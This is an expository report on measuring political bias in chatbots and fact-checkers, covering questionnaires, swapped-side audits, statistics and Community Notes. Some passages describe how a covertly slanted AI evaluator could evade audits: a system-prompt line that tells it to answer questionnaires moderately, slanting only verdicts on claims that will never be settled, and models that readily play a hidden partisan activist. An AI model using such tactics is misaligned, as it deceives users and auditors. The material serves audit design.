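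Questionnaires are more reliable for tracking change, because the flaws in the questions stay the same from one run to the next. Brookings found that chatbots other than Grok had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. When a model's score jumps suddenly, an auditor can look for a new version or system prompt from around that time, even if the score is hard to interpret.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

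All these audits used models without a user's history. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question even if neither says anything about themselves when asking it. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton University researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their preliminary results.

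Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Typical questions were how tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for if the user cared most about the cost of living. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. The results depend on those judges being reliable.

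With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That is about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, as if one answer in twelve had moved by a full point. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the shift came from what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes their finding that the answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

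The researchers also say that personalised answers contain more partisan slant. Their evidence is that an answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. This shows that memory changed the answers, but not that it made them more slanted. In one of their examples, a Republican in Ohio got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and a neutral 0 with it on, so personalisation moved the answer towards the user's party and removed its slant. In another, a Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer without memory and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with it.

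The effect looks tiny next to the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel measured, but the two studies differ in several ways. Few people state their party before asking about tariffs, and ChatGPT's memory may contain few clues about it. A model writing a paragraph can also shift its emphasis slightly, which a forced choice doesn't allow. The Princeton comparison may also understate personalisation, since models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

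### What a disguised advocate could hide

The election fact-checker described at the start of the report, which goes easy on party A, could pass all of these tests. It issues verdicts on claims, while political questionnaires measure only opinions. Its opinions could be perfectly centrist even if it rates party A's doubtful claims "mostly true". Another model could treat both parties alike despite having strong opinions.

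The fact-checker's operator could easily defeat questionnaires by adding one line to the system prompt telling the model to answer them moderately. The Political Compass has used essentially the same 62 statements since 2001, and the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study readily recognised the survey format. Asking the questions in many languages and formats, as Debevc and colleagues did, would catch a clumsy instruction but probably not a general instruction to avoid taking political positions.

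A political questionnaire could miss a narrow slant even if the evaluator did nothing to hide it. Suppose an energy company paid for an evaluator that opposed environmental regulation and was neutral about everything else. Switching between the two extreme answers to one economic statement on the Political Compass moves the score by an average of 1.11 points, so switching from mild agreement to mild disagreement would move it by less. Changing the test's language can shift the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so an auditor could easily mistake the company's influence for an effect of translation.

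An advocate could also show its slant only to particular people, such as undecided voters in one state. Auditors who use a developer connection with no user history would never see it. The Princeton method comes closer to catching this because it uses real accounts, but it measures only the difference between each user's answers with memory on and off. If ChatGPT favoured one party equally in both settings, the measured effect of memory would be zero.

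## How do swapped-side tests expose unequal treatment?

A swapped-side test gives an evaluator the same task twice, changing only the side, then compares the answers. Unlike an opinion questionnaire, it measures how the evaluator treats each side.

### The logic of a swap

Suppose an auditor suspects the election fact-checker. She invents a housing law and a politician who says, "Our law cut rents by 4%." She also supplies the evidence, which is that rents fell 4% in the year after the law took effect. In one chat the politician belongs to party A, and in another to party B. The answers might differ like this:

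| | Politician from party A | Politician from party B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Mostly true | Misleading |
| Tone | She "notes" that rents fell | She "claims" credit |
| Caveat | Other causes, in the last sentence | Other causes, in the first sentence |
| Burden of proof | Accepts the fall in rents as support | Wants a study that isolates the law's effect |

Either answer is defensible on its own, because the fall in rents fits the claim but doesn't prove that the law caused it. However, the auditor knows that the evidence was identical in both cases, so it can't explain why the verdicts differ.

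A difference between the answers to the two versions could still be due to chance. The tester should therefore run each version several times in new chats to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. She should also test many other claims to see whether the differences keep favouring the same party. If the evaluator also writes or advises, she should compare how much help it gives each party, since it might write a full speech for one and only an outline for the other.

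### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic, an AI developer, describes the best-known test of this kind in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story. The two requests in each pair address the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One pair, for example, deals with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

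An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures. "Even-handedness" is the share of pairs in which both sides got similarly deep, engaged and well-supported answers. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. The other two measures are how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses.

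Phan and colleagues reran the test on newer models in 2026. These are the even-handedness scores from both runs:

| Developer | Anthropic's run, November 2025 | Rerun, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82% |
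| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 66% | – |

Grok's refusals also rose, from almost none to 10%. But Anthropic had run Grok with its system prompt and used a Claude model as the judge, while Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and don't say whether they included a system prompt for Grok. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness, so the new version may not explain the entire fall. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

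Anthropic has an interest in a test on which Claude does well. Still, it ranked two competitors above its own models and published the prompts, so other researchers could repeat the test.

A bigger limitation is that each pair can only pass or fail. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the judge gives a probability that a pair is even-handed, and the pair passes if the probability is above 0.5. A model whose answers are slightly imbalanced in every pair could therefore score near 100%. Judges also disagree about what should pass. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, whereas Claude failed them.

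### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. An AI judge checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It gives a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

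GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI's questions are closer to what people type than a template with one blank. They can also reveal a model that is equally unfair to everyone, which a swapped-side test would miss. But the paired questions differ in more than the side they take. One charged question about the American border asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", while its counterpart asks why the country doesn't use the military to stop an invasion. These questions call for different answers, so a difference between the answers is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Grading each answer alone also misses the kind of slant in the rent example, where each answer would look reasonable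 by itself.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to the fact that most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand concerned a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

### Covert political bias

Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, designed their main test to measure covert political bias. They use 50 topic pairs, each matching a left-coded subject with a right-coded one, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask the model to describe or argue how "good", "bad", "right" or "wrong" each subject is, using five forms of request, which produces 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers.

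In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Islam and Christianity. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. For Christianity, it listed ten ways the religion had been harmful. The comparison shows unequal treatment because GPT-5.5 stated a rule about all religions but applied it only to Islam.

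The AI judge looks for 38 techniques in seven categories. The examples here adapt the techniques to two political parties.

| Category | Techniques | How it could favour party A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information selection | 5 | Covers A's successes and B's failures |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Opens with B's scandal and puts A's in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | A's leader "evolved", while B's leader "flip-flopped" |
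| Agency and causality | 7 | "Mistakes were made" under A, but B "made mistakes" |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | A's expert is "respected", while B's is "partisan" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answers a criticism of A by mentioning a similar fault in B |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Calls an issue "complex" only when the evidence hurts A |

The list is not entirely neutral. For example, it treats giving weight to identity in hiring or admissions as a technique of bias, which supporters of affirmative action would dispute.

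### Two scores, and how to game each

Sentiment Consistency measures whether the model's rhetoric is symmetrical. The judge reads both answers in a pair and gives 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. Phan and colleagues average these scores and convert the result to a percentage, where 100% means no detectable asymmetry.

A model can do well on this measure by being equally unhelpful to everyone. If it answers every request with caveats and a remark that people disagree, the judge will find little asymmetry. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, roughly fits this pattern. It scored 48.6% on Sentiment Consistency, higher than every newer commercial model that Phan and colleagues tested, but it was seldom very helpful.

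Helpfulness Consistency is meant to detect this. The judge grades each answer separately, from 0 for unhelpful to 2 for a direct answer with specific evidence. Claude 3 Opus scored only 24.4%. But a model can do well on this second measure by uncritically arguing whatever the user asks. Each answer would then be persuasive and one-sided, and the judge would probably find differences in how the model praised or attacked the two subjects. A model has to do well on both measures to avoid both faults.

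| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before extra training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

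GPT-5.5's 38.0% corresponds to an average bias score of 1.24 out of 2. Because no pair can score above 2, at least 62% of its pairs must have shown some asymmetry. The same model passed 90% of Anthropic's pairs, with GPT-5.5 as the judge in both tests. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests themselves, because Phan and colleagues count slight differences and compare answers about two different subjects.

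The form of the request also affects the result. Grok 4.1 Fast's Sentiment Consistency was 71.0% when the request began "Argue that" and 18.0% when it began "Tell me how", so an auditor who used only one of these forms could have reported either figure.

Both names are a little misleading. Helpfulness Consistency is an average over all the answers, so it doesn't measure consistency. A model that fully helped with every left-coded subject and refused every right-coded one would score 50%, and so would a model that gave partial help with everything. Sentiment Consistency measures unequal treatment but leaves out its direction, even though the judge notes which side each asymmetry favours. A score of 38.0% could therefore describe a model that always favours the left or one that favours each side half the time. An auditor would also need the direction to detect a disguised advocate.

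Phan and colleagues also placed several models on a scale of policy preferences, with Democratic politicians at the negative end and Republicans at the positive end. Grok 4.3 was nearest to the middle, at +3.0, and GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, yet Grok 4.3 treated paired subjects less evenly.

### Training a model to be consistent

Anthropic gives Claude a public system prompt that asks for even-handedness. When Phan and colleagues added it to Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The prompt tells Claude to end a persuasive piece by presenting opposing views, and the helpfulness judge penalises large amounts of such material. Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety disagree about how an even-handed assistant should respond to a request for a one-sided argument.

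Phan and colleagues preferred to train the model, using about 1,000 prompts and rewards from another AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half the prompts asked how good or bad something was and earned rewards for substantive help. The others asked the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. For these, the reward was a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score:

- a balanced answer that reached a real conclusion earned 4 × 3 = 12;
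- a balanced answer that sat on the fence earned 4 × 1 = 4;
- a strongly slanted answer that reached a real conclusion earned 1 × 3 = 3;
- an answer that only listed facts earned nothing, however balanced it was.

Multiplying the two scores means a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. The trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, beat every commercial model on both measures. It also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, which uses very different prompts, so it had learned more than the wording of its training questions. But by the same arithmetic as before, at least 38.5% of its pairs were still uneven.

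### Do ordinary models behave like disguised advocates?

In their introduction, Phan and colleagues make the stronger claim that frontier models often answer political questions "indistinguishably" from a model told to appear neutral while covertly pushing the user towards partisan beliefs. If that is right, users of an ordinary chatbot often get much the same text that a disguised advocate would give them.

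Their paper does not report an experiment that tests this. The closest it comes is an audit of their training examples. They instructed four models to act as a secret left-wing or right-wing activist who seems neutral and makes no incorrect claims. A judge then rated how much the left-wing and right-wing versions of each answer differed. The difference was strong in 99.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's pairs, 98.5% of Grok 4.3's and 94.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.5 was either much worse at the task or less willing to do it, and 55.4% of its pairs differed faintly or not at all.

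The audit compares covert activists only with each other, not with the model's normal answers. The judge was also given both sets of instructions, which showed it what to look for. The audit does show that disguised advocates are easy to make, since three of the four models acted as one almost every time when prompted with a single paragraph.

A proper test would mix normal answers with secretly steered answers to the same questions and ask judges who hadn't seen the instructions to pick out the steered ones. If the judges did little better than guessing, the claim would hold. The low Sentiment Consistency scores make the claim plausible, but many kinds of uneven writing could produce those scores.

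### Swapping countries

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested models on paired descriptions of war crimes and other violations of international law, identical except that the attacking country and the victim were swapped. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the victim. A slanted model might call the same military action a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when the other does.

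The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 5,600 pairs. Their AI judge scored each pair from 0 to 15 by adding up differences in framing, severity, depth of argument, use of legal standards and assignment of responsibility.

They also measured how uneven the models were when politics was not the cause. Half of the country pairs were controls, either fictional countries such as Estrygon and Barataria or real ones with no serious recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. When the researchers reworded only the opening sentence and kept the countries the same, the results still differed considerably. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls.

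Without those baselines, the raw scores would be misleading. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B had one of the highest scores for countries in conflict or tension, 4.53, but it also scored 3.75 on the controls, so most of its unevenness was general inconsistency. Phan and colleagues report no comparable baseline, so it is hard to know how much of GPT-5.5's asymmetry is political.

The two Qwen models from Alibaba stood out more clearly. Their scores for conflicts involving China were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than for other conflicts, while no other model's score rose by more than 0.55. They were uneven partly because they rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries, which the smaller Qwen model did in 22.3% of pairs involving conflict or tension. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, but partly because it often refused both versions, another case of uniform caution.

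### Swapping people, firms and authors

Auditors can also swap named people and firms, and one such audit gathered 1.9 billion data points. The direction of a slant can depend on the task. Huff and Lucas, cited by Phan and colleagues, found that models were quicker to call a hypothetical incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if he was Christian or left-wing. But GPT-5.5 shielded Islam from criticism in the example above, so an auditor who tried only one of these tasks could draw the wrong conclusion about how models treat Muslims in general.

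The cleanest swap changes only the stated author of a text. Germani and Spitale did this in the Zurich study described earlier, in which models agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people. The wording stayed the same, so the content can't explain the lower agreement.

An author's identity is sometimes relevant. An evaluator may reasonably give more weight to an eyewitness than to somebody who was elsewhere. But it has no such reason to agree less with an argument about a controversial topic because the writer is Chinese. Swapping the author's identity also suits tests of a fact-checker, whose job is to judge claims regardless of who made them.

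### How many pairs does an auditor need?

An auditor can test whether an evaluator favours party A by setting aside the pairs it treated equally and counting how often A did better in the rest. An evaluator that was inconsistent but unbiased would favour each party in about half of those remaining pairs.

Suppose that it really favours A in 60% of the pairs it treats unequally. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an evaluator with no lean and wants an 80% chance of catching this one. The number of unequal pairs she needs is:

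n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the evaluator treats only one pair in five unequally, she must run about 194 × 5 = 970 pairs to find 194 unequal ones. Detecting a smaller lean takes many more pairs.

| Unequal pairs that favour A | Unequal pairs needed | Total pairs, if one in five is unequal |
| --- | --- | --- |
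| 55% | 783 | 3,915 |
| 60% | 194 | 970 |
| 70% | 47 | 235 |
| 75% | 29 | 145 |

The 1,350 pairs in Anthropic's test and the 1,000 in the Center for AI Safety's both seem to be enough to catch a 60% lean. But the calculation assumes that each pair is a fresh piece of evidence, and twenty pairs about Obama and Reagan are not. If results within a topic had a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,000 pairs would carry only as much information as:

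1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345 independent ones.

Anthropic's pairs cover more topics, with only nine pairs per topic, so by the same calculation they would provide as much information as 750 independent pairs. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore add new topics before adding more questions about the same ones.

A slant confined to one topic is harder to catch. If an evaluator treats the two sides unequally in all 20 pairs on a topic, at least 15 pairs must favour the same side for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so an auditor who checks 50 topics separately should expect about two false alarms. If she suspects that an energy company has paid for an evaluator's views on regulation, she should write a few hundred pairs about regulation.

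Very large audits have the opposite problem. With 1.9 billion independent comparisons, a split of 50.01% to 49.99% would be highly statistically significant, though no reader would notice it. At that scale, the size of a difference matters much more than its statistical significance.

### Are the two sides ever equivalent?

The main objection to these tests is that they treat different things as if they were the same. Socialism and capitalism have different histories, and so do Islam and Christianity. An evaluator that described each accurately would write different answers, which the judge might call bias.

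Some of the 50 topic pairs are poor matches. One pairs "systemic racism", as the left-coded subject, with "rugged individualism". Arguing that systemic racism is good means defending racism, which the left opposes more strongly than anything the model might write about individualism. If the model refuses, it hasn't favoured either party. Other pairs, such as empathy and logic or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, match cultural stereotypes more than political positions.

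Poorly matched pairs are less of a problem when two models answer the same questions, because the pairs are equally flawed for both. They don't by themselves explain why Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4% and Grok 4.3 scored 25.2%. The trained Qwen model scored 61.5%, so the subjects themselves don't limit a model to 38.0%. A critic could answer that the training taught Qwen to write similar things about subjects that really differ, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

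An impartial evaluator may reach different conclusions about the two sides, as long as it applies the same standards to both. For example, it might find more evidence for one criticism of Christianity than for a similar criticism of Islam. But it must demand the same kind of evidence for both, and it must not refuse one request under a rule that it ignores for the other.

The best reply is to change less. Inventing the politicians, as in the rent example, removes their real records, and swapping only the author leaves the text untouched. Even these tests are imperfect. Abboud and colleagues admit that a real country's name brings its history with it, and that a model may treat two versions differently because one seems less plausible. For instance, a war started by Taiwan against China is harder to imagine than the reverse. When the researchers told the models to accept the scenario as given,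 the two Qwen models and one other became more even-handed, which suggests plausibility explained part of the difference.

Invented cases avoid this problem, but an evaluator might treat imaginary politicians fairly and still protect a real candidate, so an auditor needs real cases too. She could ask supporters of both parties which pairs of real cases they consider fair matches and keep only those that both groups accept.

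## When does a lopsided record reflect the facts instead of bias?

PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, rates Republicans' statements false about three times as often as Democrats', according to research cited by Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. The ratio alone can't show whether PolitiFact is biased against Republicans, Republicans make more false claims, or PolitiFact picks different kinds of claims from each party.

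If one party makes more false claims than the other, a fact-checker who faults both equally often is creating false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally well supported when the evidence favours one. A fact-checker could do this to escape accusations of bias. An advocate for the less accurate party could also use it as a disguise, by promising equal numbers of bad verdicts, which many readers would take for fairness.

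### Equal standards, error rates and outcomes

Suppose a fact-checker examines 400 claims from each of two parties and demands the same evidence from both. It also makes errors at the same rates for both, missing 10% of each party's false claims and wrongly faulting 10% of each party's true ones.

| | Party A | Party B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims made | 50 | 150 |
| True claims made | 350 | 250 |
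| False claims faulted | 45 | 135 |
| True claims wrongly faulted | 35 | 25 |
| All claims faulted | 80 | 160 |

The checker faults B twice as often as A, but B made three times as many false claims, so even this lopsided record understates the difference between them.

To fault each party 80 times, the checker would have to withdraw 80 of its verdicts against B. Even if those 80 included all 25 mistaken ones, the other 55 would be correct. The checker would then miss 70 of B's 150 false claims, or 47%, while missing only 10% of A's.

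Party A could also complain, since 35 of the 80 verdicts against it are wrong (44%), compared with 25 of the 160 against B (16%). This gap exists only because A made more true claims, which gave the checker more chances to fault one by mistake. An auditor comparing how the parties were treated should therefore divide the mistaken verdicts against each party by the number of true claims it made, not by the total number of verdicts against it.

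Equal standards don't guarantee equal error rates. A checker that accepts only official statistics will fault more of B's true claims than of A's if A talks mostly about the budget and B talks about crimes that victims seldom report.

### Suspensions on Twitter

Mohsen Mosleh and four co-authors examined the common complaint that social media companies punish conservatives unfairly in a Nature paper, which Mosleh (2024) summarises in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Donald Trump and half Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

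The researchers also examined the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites (20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news). Critics could dismiss those ratings as liberal, so politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites too. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* also used both kinds of rater and found, by both sets of ratings, that people who followed politicians with worse PolitiFact records shared lower-quality news.

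A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced much of the gap in suspensions, but that doesn't show that Twitter applied one. Companies suspend accounts for other reasons, and a low-quality site sometimes publishes an accurate article. The researchers accept that their analysis can't rule out platform bias. David Rand, a coauthor, adds that the users studied don't represent Americans in general, and that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

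### Whose posts receive Community Notes?

Community Notes, a feature of X, lets volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows the ones that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its "bridging" algorithm does this by fitting a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how generously people rate notes in general, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from who has agreed with whom. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful the note is after accounting for viewpoint and generosity. Roughly speaking, X displays the note if i_n reaches 0.40.

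Suppose that μ is 0.2, i_u is zero for everyone, and two camps of raters sit at +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp gives a note 1 (helpful) and everyone in the second gives it 0. The values that fit are i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. X doesn't show the note, and the answer stays the same even if the first camp has nine times as many raters. Under the majority rule that X used until 2022, the same note would have passed, since 90% of the ratings were favourable and the rule required 84%. If 80% of each camp had rated the note helpful and the rest had given it 0, i_n would be 0.6 and X would display it. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which this example leaves out.)

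This makes Community Notes a useful check on the claim that fact-checkers' politics explain their verdicts. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Of the notes volunteers wrote, 60% were about Republicans' posts. Among the 19,569 notes that raters from both camps found helpful, the share was 70%, or 2.3 times as many as for Democrats. Republicans' posting volume can't explain the gap, because Democrats posted more in a random sample of 474,394 tweets. That sample is an imperfect baseline, however, because volunteers tend to write about prominent accounts.

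If the imbalance came from Democratic volunteers targeting Republicans, the need for agreement across camps should have reduced it. Instead it grew. The ratio of 2.3 has two parts:

1.50 (notes written) × 1.54 (chance that a note succeeds) ≈ 2.3

A sceptic who distrusts the volunteers' choice of posts could discard the first number but would still have to explain the second, the share of notes rated "helpful". Volunteers wrote 1,011 notes about Biden's posts, and only 13 earned that status. But this share also depends on more than the posts' accuracy. If partisans write many frivolous notes about Democrats, the share will fall however accurate the posts are. The algorithm also can't display a note that nobody has written. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging doesn't correct bias by omission, so misleading posts by Democrats could go uncorrected if few people wrote good notes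 about them.

Displayed notes can disappear as new ratings arrive. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that 30.2% of them did, slightly more often when the post's author leaned left. By a rough calculation, leaving all of these notes out of the count would raise a true ratio of about 2.2 to 2.3, so their disappearance explains very little of the imbalance.

AI evaluators produce a similar record. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, in 2025. Both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, although Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company and most of the partisans who consulted it were Republicans. But the two chatbots could share a slant, since most models lean left on political questionnaires, so their ratings are weaker evidence of a real difference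 in accuracy than they seem. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

### Who chooses the claims and the standard?

An evaluator can judge every claim correctly and still produce a misleading record through its choice of claims. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) shows how much that choice matters.

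| Evaluator | Who chooses the claims | Share of verdicts that were "true" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39 professional fact-checking organisations | Mostly staff | 8% |
| Community Notes on posts that users had queried with Grok | Volunteers | 27.3% |
| Grok | Users who ask it | 51.4% |
| Wisconsin Watch, one of the 39 | Readers who send questions | 73.7% |

This doesn't mean that Wisconsin Watch is nine times as lenient as the average fact-checker. Most fact-checkers look for claims that seem wrong, so the share of a party's checked claims that they rate false is a poor measure of how often the party is wrong. Community Notes goes further and never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X showed none of them. The displayed notes therefore include no confirmations of a party's true claims, even if people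 often doubt those claims.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ran into the same problem with 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked over 15 years. Compared with statements rated true, those rated false were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. The false statements also tended to be more hostile to Democrats, so debunking them mostly helped that party. Either the fact-checkers preferred to debunk attacks on Democrats or more false attacks on Democrats were circulating. Finding out which would require a representative sample of all misinformation, and nobody knows what the full population looks like.

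Critics also object to who sets the standard. Renault and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies relied mostly on fact-checkers, journalists and academics, whose own politics might have produced the asymmetry. GFCN accuses Western fact-checkers of this more crudely. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, told a conference in June 2026 that fact-checkers had been "accused of bias even when we made every effort to be fair" (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). That effort is a good answer to a charge of deliberate advocacy, but fact-checkers who sincerely try to be fair could still have an unintended slant.

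Somebody must also decide what counts as a fault. A checker that penalises false figures but ignores misleading omissions will favour whichever party deceives mainly by leaving things out, even if it applies that rule evenly. A party that gets to choose the standard may therefore gain an advantage without anyone breaking it.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to use claims that are settled later. An auditor records the evaluator's verdicts on disputed claims, waits for a court ruling, an official count or a revised statistic to settle some of them, and then calculates the error rates for each party. Suppose the evaluator wrongly faults 10% of A's true claims and 20% of B's. She would need about 200 settled true claims from each party for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm as before. She must use verdicts recorded in advance,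 because a newer model may have learned the answers in training. The worst disputes may never be settled, and a clever advocate would judge fairly on claims that will soon be checked, such as next week's election count, and slant its verdicts only on claims that no official body will ever resolve.

Random selection stops the evaluator from choosing which claims to check. For example, an auditor could list every checkable claim in a year of parliamentary debates and randomly draw 400 from each party. But she still has to choose where the claims come from, and a party might be careful in parliament but reckless in its online advertisements. A random sample also gives an obscure remark the same weight as a lie that reached millions of people. Letting users choose the claims, as Grok does, doesn't solve the selection problem, since *@Grok Is This True?* found that supporters of both parties asked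 more often about Republicans' posts.

A panel balanced between two camps prevents either from imposing its judgement, as in Mosleh's study, but it works badly when the camps disagree about the fact itself. If 90% of camp A but only 10% of camp B correctly call a claim false, the panel will split evenly. A reader who saw only the total might think the evidence was evenly divided too.

Bridging avoids that mistake by treating the split as a sign of partisanship, but it then leaves the claim without a verdict. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares Community Notes before and after it dropped majority rule in February 2022. Volunteers' ratings divided less along partisan lines after the change, although they rated each other's notes negatively more often. Independent evaluators scored the later notes as more helpful,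 but with only 160 notes the difference could have been chance. Fewer notes received a status under the new rule. The study can't prove that the algorithm caused these changes, because the volunteers and the platform were changing as well.

The missing verdicts are a serious drawback. X displayed only about 10% of the notes in Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs's data, and displayed notes were more likely to disappear later if they concerned politics or health. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the raters whose views were most opposed to the note writer's, the helpfulness scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. The simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the algorithm suppresses many helpful notes even when every rater is honest, and that a small minority of dishonest raters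 can suppress many more. A party's supporters can therefore block a correct note that hurts their party by refusing to agree with the note. So although agreement across camps is good evidence for the notes that pass, the absence of a note is poor evidence that a post was accurate.

### Should AI stop issuing verdicts?

Asmolov makes the more radical proposal that AI systems should lay out competing interpretations of an event and the assumptions behind them, instead of ruling on who is right. He worries that governments will build national AI models whose fact-checks contradict one another, and that each country's citizens will treat their own model as the authority. He thinks an authoritarian state would find it harder to take over a system that explains several views than one that issues verdicts. The system's answers would have separate layers for verifiable claims, contested interpretations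 and underlying assumptions, and it might stage a debate between recognisable viewpoints.

Showing the rival arguments suits loosely worded questions, such as who "provoked" the war in Ukraine, because readers learn more from the arguments than from a "false" label. Asmolov denies that all claims are equally valid and describes the idea as exploratory and largely untested.

The objection is that such a system could reward anyone willing to dispute a settled fact. The killings of civilians in Bucha are well documented, but GFCN and the Russian Foreign Ministry dispute them. If public disagreement is enough to move a claim into the contested layer, a government can move it there by publishing denials. This would help the deniers, because readers who knew the massacre happened would now be told that there are two views of it.

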